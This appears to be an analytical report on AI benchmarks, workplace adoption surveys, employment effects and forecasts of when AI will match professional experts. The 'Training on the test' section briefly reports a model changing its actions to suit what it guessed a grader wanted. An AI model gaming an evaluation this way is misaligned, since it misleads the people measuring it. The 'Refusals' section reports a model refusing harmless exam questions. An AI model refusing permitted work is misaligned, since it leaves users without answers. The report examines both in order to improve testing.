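In all three tests, the AI gets one request, works alone and hands in one result. An employee would ask what the client meant, show someone a draft and change their approach if needed. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the task needs. APEX-Agents is more realistic because it adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but none of the tests places the work within a company's wider policies and strategy. Brand and Burnham expect that an AI with top scores would change professional work much as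 coding agents changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

The choice of tasks also distorts each test's scores. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that graders can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of multimedia work. APEX-Agents uses tasks that were made harder for AI models, so they may be harder than ordinary work. GDPval lets models search the web, and about 5% of its public tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One involves analyzing the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

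Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, illustrate how a task that comes with a tidy set of files can leave out part of the job. In one GDPval task, a reporter edits a story from sources that someone has already collected. JobBench's task for reporters requires comparing several years of water-quality data with official guidance, finding where pollution exceeded the limits and identifying the communities at risk. The researchers chose such tasks because workers said they wanted to delegate them. The best system scored 45.9% on JobBench's main set in May.

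Other gaps appear only in comparisons of many benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, who found that agent benchmarks are mostly about computing, also sorted the tasks by skill. Two skills, getting information and working with computers, dominate the benchmarks but account for less than 6% of US employment when weighted by their importance in each occupation. Interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs, hardly appears. GDPval, the broadest benchmark they examined, covered less than half of their categories of work.

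Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. This is convenient, but it leaves out difficulties professionals face, such as unclear goals and colleagues who disagree. They recommend covering neglected fields such as management and law, using realistic combinations of skills, and scoring intermediate steps as well as the final result. A builder could also start from a record of how professionals spend their week and report what share of those hours the test covers.

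### Is the human baseline any good?

Human baselines are often weaker than the word "expert" suggests. The diagnosticians, for example, worked without textbooks or colleagues. Even Humanity's First Exam has an incomplete baseline. Four people each answered one version of every question once, without a calculator. Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three of the four got right, and on those questions the four were right 90.8% of the time.

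The best models score 96% to 98% on one try, which is above the human figure. Nobody measured how often one person would answer correctly all 16 times, so the models' 86% on that measure doesn't show that they are less consistent than people. Testers who want AI to be right every time should hold human experts to the same standard by having them repeatedly attempt slightly different versions of the same task.

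A baseline from one kind of task can't stand in for another, because people and models find different things hard. Across the exam's question categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). The models almost always got logical deduction right, though people did worst on it, and struggled with counting objects, which people found easy.

Having people attempt the tasks also exposes flawed questions. When new experts tried 96 of the *APEX-Agents* tasks, they found a minor problem with the instructions, grading criteria or task information in 10% of them. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions after auditing them for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults, even though people had solved the original question in each group. If such faults remain in a test, even a perfect system can't score 100%.

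### Training on the test

A model that has seen a test's answers in training may score well without being able to do similar work. This may partly explain GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on older browser flaws.

The usual remedy is to keep most of the test private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest. Models rank almost identically on the public part and the full test, so a model that later does much better on the public part may have trained on it. But outsiders can't check a private test for bad questions or unfair grading.

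A model can also act on what it thinks a grader wants, even in a test it has never seen. In one trial run of Bank-World, Gemini considered paying a customer a single credit of $204, but split the payment in two because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". Both methods were acceptable, so the guess did no harm. Testers can make such guesses less likely by removing signs that the task is a test, as Rupawalla did after finding several cases.

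### Scaffolds and budgets

A score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software around the model. Koc and colleagues ran 18 models in the same five scaffolds. For a typical model, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 8.3 percentage points, while the best and worst models in a typical scaffold differed by 47.9. But among the five best models, the two gaps were about the same size, at 9.6 points between scaffolds and 7.9 between models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 65.3% of attempts in a scaffold called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. A small lead in a ranking may therefore come from the scaffold rather than the model.

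Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model does. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 50.5% on ShellBench at its lowest reasoning setting and 66.4% at its highest. It ranked fourth when Koc and colleagues averaged each model's scores across all settings, but first when each model used its highest setting.

A poor scaffold or a small budget makes AI look less capable than it is. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, agents had only an hour per project and little relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. Even after improvements, agents working in Linux couldn't use Photoshop, which many designers rely on.

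The opposite error occurs when a tester spends more than any customer would. Developers can avoid both errors by publishing scores at several budgets, with the cost and scaffold for each, and by including the set-up that customers get.

### Refusals

Safety filters sometimes block harmless work. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, but one refusal failed a whole group of 16 answers, so refusals lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless and a user would have got no answer.

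Counting refusals as failures suits an employer, but not someone who wants to know what the model could do without its filters. Testers should therefore publish the refusal rate and two scores, one that counts refusals as failures and one that leaves out the refused tasks. The second score only estimates the model's ability without filters, because the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. To measure that ability directly, a developer has to run the same tasks with the filters switched off.

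## How widely is AI deployed for professional work?

Test scores measure what an AI system can do but don't show whether people use it. About half of US employees now use AI at work, but only about one in six use it every day. No national survey measures how much professional work AI does without a person checking it. These are different levels of deployment, illustrated here with an accounting firm.

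| Level | What happens at the firm |
|---|---|
| Access | The firm pays for an AI tool, whether or not anyone opens it |
| Occasional use | An accountant asks it about an unfamiliar tax rule a few times a year |
| Daily use | She uses it every day to search files and draft emails |
| AI does the work, with a human check | An agent reconciles the accounts and she reviews each reconciliation |
| AI does the work without a human check | The agent's reconciliations go straight into the books |

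Someone can use AI heavily every day without reaching the next level, where AI does the task itself. An accountant who asks a chatbot fifty questions a day, for example, still closes the books herself. A firm can also be at different levels for different tasks, such as letting AI sort its email unchecked while using no AI in its audits.

### What the surveys count

The polling company Gallup asks US employees how often they use AI in their jobs. The August 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the earlier ones come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

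| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Daily use of AI grew by more than half in a year, much faster than overall use, so existing users are relying on it more. But daily use doesn't mean AI does much of the job. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

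The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The latest rate is 25.0%, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg also says that "another 28.2%" expect to use AI within six months, but that figure probably includes current users, which would imply a rise of about three percentage points rather than a doubling. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 17% to 20% of businesses using AI between December and May and 20% to 23% expecting to be using it six months later.

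Older Census figures aren't comparable with these because the survey question changed in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks whether the business uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that uses AI only to write advertisements would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

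The consulting firm McKinsey reports much higher numbers. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. These figures include organisations that are scaling agents in only one department, and the rates for any one department are much lower. The three highest, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, are 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering.

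In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant.

Anthropic classifies a conversation as automated if Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user, and as augmented if the two work together. Anthropic reports that 45% of conversations on Claude's chat service were automated and 52% augmented in November 2025. PPC Land reports that the augmented share was 53% in February 2026. These categories don't cover what users do with the result afterward. If a lawyer types "translate this contract", the conversation counts as automated even if the lawyer then checks every clause.

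The product also affects how much people delegate. Anthropic (2026), in its June report on Claude's economic effects, found that the median session producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products but a single human prompt in the coding agent Claude Code. About two-thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more on the same tasks, rather than choosing different tasks. So a shift from chatbots to agents could raise the share of work that AI does on its own even if the models stopped improving.

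The table sorts the main statistics by the level they measure.

| Statistic | What it counts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 49% say their organisation has integrated AI (Gallup, August 2026) | Employees | Access |
| 53% use AI at least a few times a year (Gallup, August 2026) | Employees | Occasional use |
| 25.0% used AI in the past two weeks (Census, late 2026) | Businesses | Occasional use, by anyone in the business |
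| 16% use AI daily (Gallup, August 2026) | Employees | Daily use |
| 40% of large organisations are scaling up agents (McKinsey, mid-2026) | Survey respondents | AI does some work, with or without a check |
| 45% of conversations are automated (Anthropic, November 2025) | Conversations with Claude | AI does the task, with or without a check |
| 37% report some effect on operating profit (McKinsey, mid-2026) | Survey respondents | None, since it measures an economic effect |

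### Why the figures differ

The Census Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts people, which explains much of the gap between their figures of 25% and 53%. For example, if a town has one company with 91 employees that uses AI and nine one-person businesses that don't, only 10% of its businesses use AI, but 91% of its workers are at a business that does.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a special set of Census questions on AI use. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, but those firms had 32% of employees. Some use of AI by workers for tasks such as writing was reported by 23% of firms, which had 41% of employees.

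Even 41% is below the 50% of employees who told Gallup in February that they used AI. If half of all employees use AI, more than 41% of them must work somewhere that has at least one user. Some managers probably don't know what their staff are doing, or don't count someone who opens a chatbot twice a year. (Gallup's sample may also include kinds of employer that the Census survey leaves out.)

McKinsey's figures are higher because of who answers its survey. The 1,719 respondents come from 97 countries, and 36% of them work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, which adopt AI sooner. Many are executives answering for a whole organisation, so they can answer yes if a single project in a company of 50,000 people uses AI. The survey is useful for comparing one year with the next, but not for estimating the share of all companies that use AI.

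A developer's usage data cover only its own customers. Computing and mathematical workers made up about 30% of the 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's linked survey, compared with 4% of US employment. These data are best for learning how people use AI once they have adopted it.

Gallup's daily figure is the most informative of these about whether AI does professional work at scale, because it comes from a random sample and measures routine use. It implies that AI is part of every working day for at most roughly one in six US employees.

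### Productivity

Most users think AI makes them more productive. In Gallup's May survey, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said it had helped their productivity and efficiency, though only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. In McKinsey's survey, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity.

Self-reports can be badly wrong, however. In early 2025, the research group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Current tools are far better, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) points out that comparing users with non-users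 is also unreliable, because AI users are more likely to have good jobs already.

Better evidence comes from measuring the same workers as they get access to AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with AI. Less experienced agents gained the most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company as a whole also produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. But Anthropic sells these tools, and its employees have unusually good access to them and chose when to adopt them.

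Even if individuals are getting more done, the share of organisations reporting a profit has stayed at 37%, partly because time saved on some tasks is a smaller share of the whole week. If searching and writing take up 20% of an employee's week and AI cuts that time by a third, it saves about 7% of the week. The company gains only if the employee spends that time on something valuable. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article about Anthropic's interviews with its business customers, describes an executive whose staff wouldn't say how much time AI was saving them because they wanted to use the ten hours a week to walk their dogs.

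### Employment

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees of ADP's clients each month through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

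Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same measure showed a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

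Employers have created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where they use it mainly to support their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. The two groups had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks after controlling for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing occupations. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

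Other studies also find that AI affects hiring more than it causes layoffs. In Bonney and colleagues' study, only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI, while 66% used it to help with tasks. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but less hiring. According to Huxiu, two-thirds of these companies had hired less because of AI and nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, but two had eliminated jobs and dismissed people.

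Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count excludes vacancies that companies never filled, and in June the bank used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. Announcements are also erratic, with employers blaming AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. A company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, so these counts are weaker evidence than payroll records.

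Whether AI is built into business functions or used by workers for their own tasks seems to matter for jobs. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that had built AI into their business functions tended to have falling employment. Once they accounted for this, workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not associated with job losses. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with chatbots mostly helping their users, while AI built into a process reduces the number of people needed.

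### Cybersecurity

AI is already finding flaws in real software on a large scale. By mid-November 2026, the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

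Fixing software flaws is much slower than finding them with AI. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). That means about 4% were marked as fixed (217 of 5,083). The true share could be higher, because some of the reports may have been recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger.

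These numbers cover one part of a security team's work, which AI does and humans then check. Searching for flaws takes much less effort with AI, but the same maintainers still do most of the confirming and fix testing, and they now have far more reports to read.

### Finance

Finance uses AI more than most industries. Gallup found that 29% of finance employees use AI daily, second only to technology at 44%. In the Census Bureau's data for the spring, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, Bonney and colleagues put the rate at 50% to 60%.

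A 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of firms used AI. More than half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Adoption rates alone can therefore be misleading, and few other surveys distinguish between using AI and letting it make decisions. The survey covers older kinds of machine learning, such as fraud detection, as well as language models, and its figures have probably changed in the two years since.

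In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents from financial institutions said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build the equivalent with AI coding tools. About 24% said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

### Healthcare

Healthcare workers use AI less often than workers in the three leading industries in Gallup's data. Daily use in the remaining industries, including healthcare, ranges from 8% to 17%. Doctors may use AI more than other healthcare workers. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% of doctors said they had used some form of AI in their practice in 2024, up from 38% in 2023, but only 21% used it for documentation such as visit notes and billing codes.

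Note-taking tools are the clearest case of AI doing a clinical task at scale. They turn the audio of a consultation into a draft record, which the doctor corrects and signs. The Permanente Medical Group, a large Californian medical practice, reported in 2025 that 7,260 of its doctors had used such a tool in about 2.6 million visits over 63 weeks. It estimated that they had saved 15,791 hours of documentation, which is only about 22 seconds per visit. Doctors may value the tools more for letting them look at the patient instead of the keyboard than for the time saved.

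An AI system needs legal permission to act without a doctor's approval, however good its clinical results are. Utah gave that permission for one task in January 2026. Under the state's pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions, excluding drugs with a high risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system may renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one.

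In the prescription-renewal pilot, a human checks the AI's work at first, and the AI can work without that check only once there is a record of checked cases. Permission to renew prescriptions is much narrower than permission to practise medicine, because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

### The life sciences

Biologists now acknowledge in their papers that they used language models almost as often as they acknowledge specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Mantell and Stewart. They use language models for literature reviews, writing and coding, among other tasks. This is evidence of use in real research, but readers can't tell from an acknowledgement how often the researchers used the model or whether they checked its work. Researchers who used a model without mentioning it aren't counted, so the real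 rate is probably higher.

AI has also helped design drugs that are now in human trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of such drugs had succeeded in the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the historical industry average. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% had succeeded, roughly the usual rate, though only a few drugs had got that far. AI may be better at designing a molecule that the body tolerates than at identifying what a drug should target to treat the disease.

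Rentosertib, a treatment for a deadly lung disease, is one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung function improved slightly after 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and worsened slightly in those on a placebo. People ran the trial, treated the patients and judged the results. AI therefore does a few of the tasks involved in developing an "AI-designed drug", a project that takes hundreds of people many years.

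### Why does use lag behind test scores?

Few people use AI daily, even if it can match experts on most of GDPval's tasks. One explanation is that its work still isn't good enough. Hong and colleagues argue that this could explain AI's slow economic impact, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake in output that meets 65% of a rubric. On this view, use should jump when quality passes the employer's standard, as it did for Epoch AI's basic charts.

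The need to check AI's work can limit its deployment even when most of that work is good. Anthropic is a useful case because a lack of access, staff training or willingness to adopt AI is unlikely to hold it back. By August, its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic.

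Checking agents' work takes longer as they produce more. If reading their output takes someone 20 hours a week now, it will take the whole 40-hour week when the output doubles. To leave time for other work, people then have to read only some of the output, and whether that is safe depends on how reliable the agents are. Suppose an accountant checks one in ten of 200 reconciliations. If 5% contain an error, she will miss about nine errors. If 0.1% do, she will usually miss none. Making agents more reliable therefore partly solves the problem of checking their work.

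Some of this burden also falls on colleagues. Anthropic's interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that take seconds to send but much longer for someone else to decipher. At one company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions.

Integration is a separate problem, because even a good model may not help if the work around it stays the same. According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, AI's benefits seem concentrated in individual tasks rather than wider workplace systems. Only 26% of employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for AI. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the organisations that profited most from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesign may have caused the profits, but companies that saw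 early profits may also have been more willing to redesign. Anthropic's interviewees also said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI.

Liability matters most where a named professional is responsible for the result, such as a doctor who signs an AI's note or an auditor who signs off accounts. It could help explain the very low rate of full autonomy in UK finance and Utah's need for a special pilot. It doesn't explain why AI isn't used more in marketing or graphic design, where a bad draft rarely leads to a lawsuit.

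Adoption figures also lag behind model releases. McKinsey finished its survey in early June and Gallup's latest figures are from August, so neither could reflect GPT-6 Astra, released in September, or Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Organisations also need time to buy a tool, approve it and train people. Adoption, which used to fall short of businesses' own forecasts, now exceeds them. In late 2023, US businesses expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. By the end of 2025 their forecasts were about right, and the latest rate is 2.3 points higher than they predicted six months earlier.

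The effect on jobs may take longer still to appear. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, employment figures collected while the economy is growing will understate how much work AI has taken over.

No study has measured how much each of these explanations contributes, and they are hard to separate. Computing firms, for example, use AI the most, but they also have the tasks AI does best, the staff most able to install it and programs that can test much of the output automatically. Delay and poor integration are the most plausible main reasons why people with access to AI don't use it daily. The effort of checking AI's output, which depends partly on the output's quality, better explains why daily users still do most of the work themselves,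 since checking is the main constraint even at Anthropic.

Of these barriers, the need for checking shrinks as models improve, and delay passes with time. A legal barrier can remain after both are gone. Even a system that never made a mistake would still need permission to renew a prescription in a state without a pilot like Utah's.

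## When do forecasters expect the threshold to be crossed?

Published forecasts of when AI will outperform experts across professional work differ by more than 20 years. Most are estimates of when AI will be able to do this, so a forecast of 2028 doesn't mean that firms will have handed most of their work to AI by then.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it is that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation. Panelists then estimated the year in which most of them will agree, assuming they do. In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

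Other forecasts use different milestones. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) covers the forecasting group Sentinel's revised date for superhuman AI. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares when its staff and US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

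| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
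| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Anthropic's staff, August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of respondents expect it by 2030 |
| US adults, August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues, March 2026 | Moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61.4% on average |

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, their chance of AGI reaches 50% by roughly 2057. That is when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. They also gave a 25% conditional chance by 2039, which is about 20% overall. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of different people's answers.

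Anthropic's percentages are shares of staff, not probabilities. The 91% figure would be the same whether those staff thought a discovery by 2030 was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not.

### Do forecasters disagree about definitions or speed?

Different definitions probably explain only a small part of the gap between the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's, because the differences work in opposite directions. Beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "virtually all tasks" is a looser requirement than "every occupation".

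By a rough calculation, changing the definition would close only about a tenth of the 22-year gap between forecasts. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range gives even odds by the end of 2027, about 14 months after the forecast. Even if another definition tripled that wait, the upper end of Planned Obsolescence's estimate, the date would move only to early 2030, a little over two years later. Wording can matter far more to people who expect slow progress, such as the AI academics whose dates for two definitions of AGI were 69 years apart.

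Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Anthropic's surveys found a similar pattern, with its staff and the public largely agreeing on what AI could already do but disagreeing on what it would do by 2030. The forecasts also differ partly because the panel answered six months before the AI Futures Project did, and its answers took into account that governments might slow AI down.

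The main disagreement about speed is whether AI has begun to accelerate AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

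They then extrapolated in several ways to estimate when AI will be able to replace the best human researchers. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run, gives a date by the end of 2027. Extending staff members' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, which adds the effect of AI improving AI, gives February 2027.

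Most of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so they aren't independent. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, the same calculation has AI speeding up progress by only about 23%, which would support a 2027 date much less strongly. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Even if AI does take over AI research in 2027, it may not soon beat the best actuaries and architects.

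Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they held different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, not about how soon such AI would arrive. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI will cross the capability threshold and still give very different dates for deployment at scale.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts that the threshold will be crossed soon rely on METR's time horizon, which measures AI models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the human completion time at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

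METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model about six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. A simple version is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

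A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. It doesn't mean that the AI can do half of all 12-hour jobs, because the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people doing them are also new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

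In the institute's spring survey, respondents forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, the increase from 1.5 hours was almost 90% of the growth that experts had expected by December. The jump was partly due to when METR published its measurement, since Anthropic had announced the model in April.

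The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, while superforecasters gave 2028 and the public gave 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have grown from 3.1 hours to eight by October 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of the test that METR released on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure is a 50% horizon, like most of METR's headline figures, it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecast. On the example curve above, though, 40 hours at 50% would mean 10 hours at 80%, which is already past the level that experts expected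 around 2030.

If the trend continues from Astra's release in September, the horizon would reach a working year, or 2,000 hours, by about mid-2028. But there are several reasons not to treat that as the date when AI can do a professional's job.

One problem is that long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, but these were still only 31 of 228. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November version added much longer tasks to address the shortage.

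A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that those taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those taking two. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across both ranges may overstate how fast AI is improving, because the first range is easier to cross.

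AI models are also weak in judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Results on companies' own work are also lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of internal research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth or a twentieth of the week-long horizon on METR's test.

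At 80% success the difference looks much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests were, even a perfect system couldn't reach 80%. The internal data are still a good reason to distrust forecasts that convert a benchmark horizon directly into a date for automating jobs.

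### Does a longer project mean a harder one?

The time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index and found that AI's success rate on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional but beyond current models, while a model may take minutes to do coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

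If a model completes 15.8% of projects at every length, its success rate never reaches 50%, so it has no 50% horizon to extrapolate. Using a horizon from software tasks instead doesn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4.17% of the freelance projects, though we might expect it to complete about half, since its software horizon is 12 hours and the median project takes 11.5.

A forecaster can extrapolate the automation rate, but the result depends heavily on the assumed curve. The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 90% around September 2030. If the odds of success (successes divided by failures) instead keep growing by the same factor each month, the rate will reach 90% around the end of 2027. Both calculations use only these two data points, and part of the rise came from larger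 budgets and a better scaffold.

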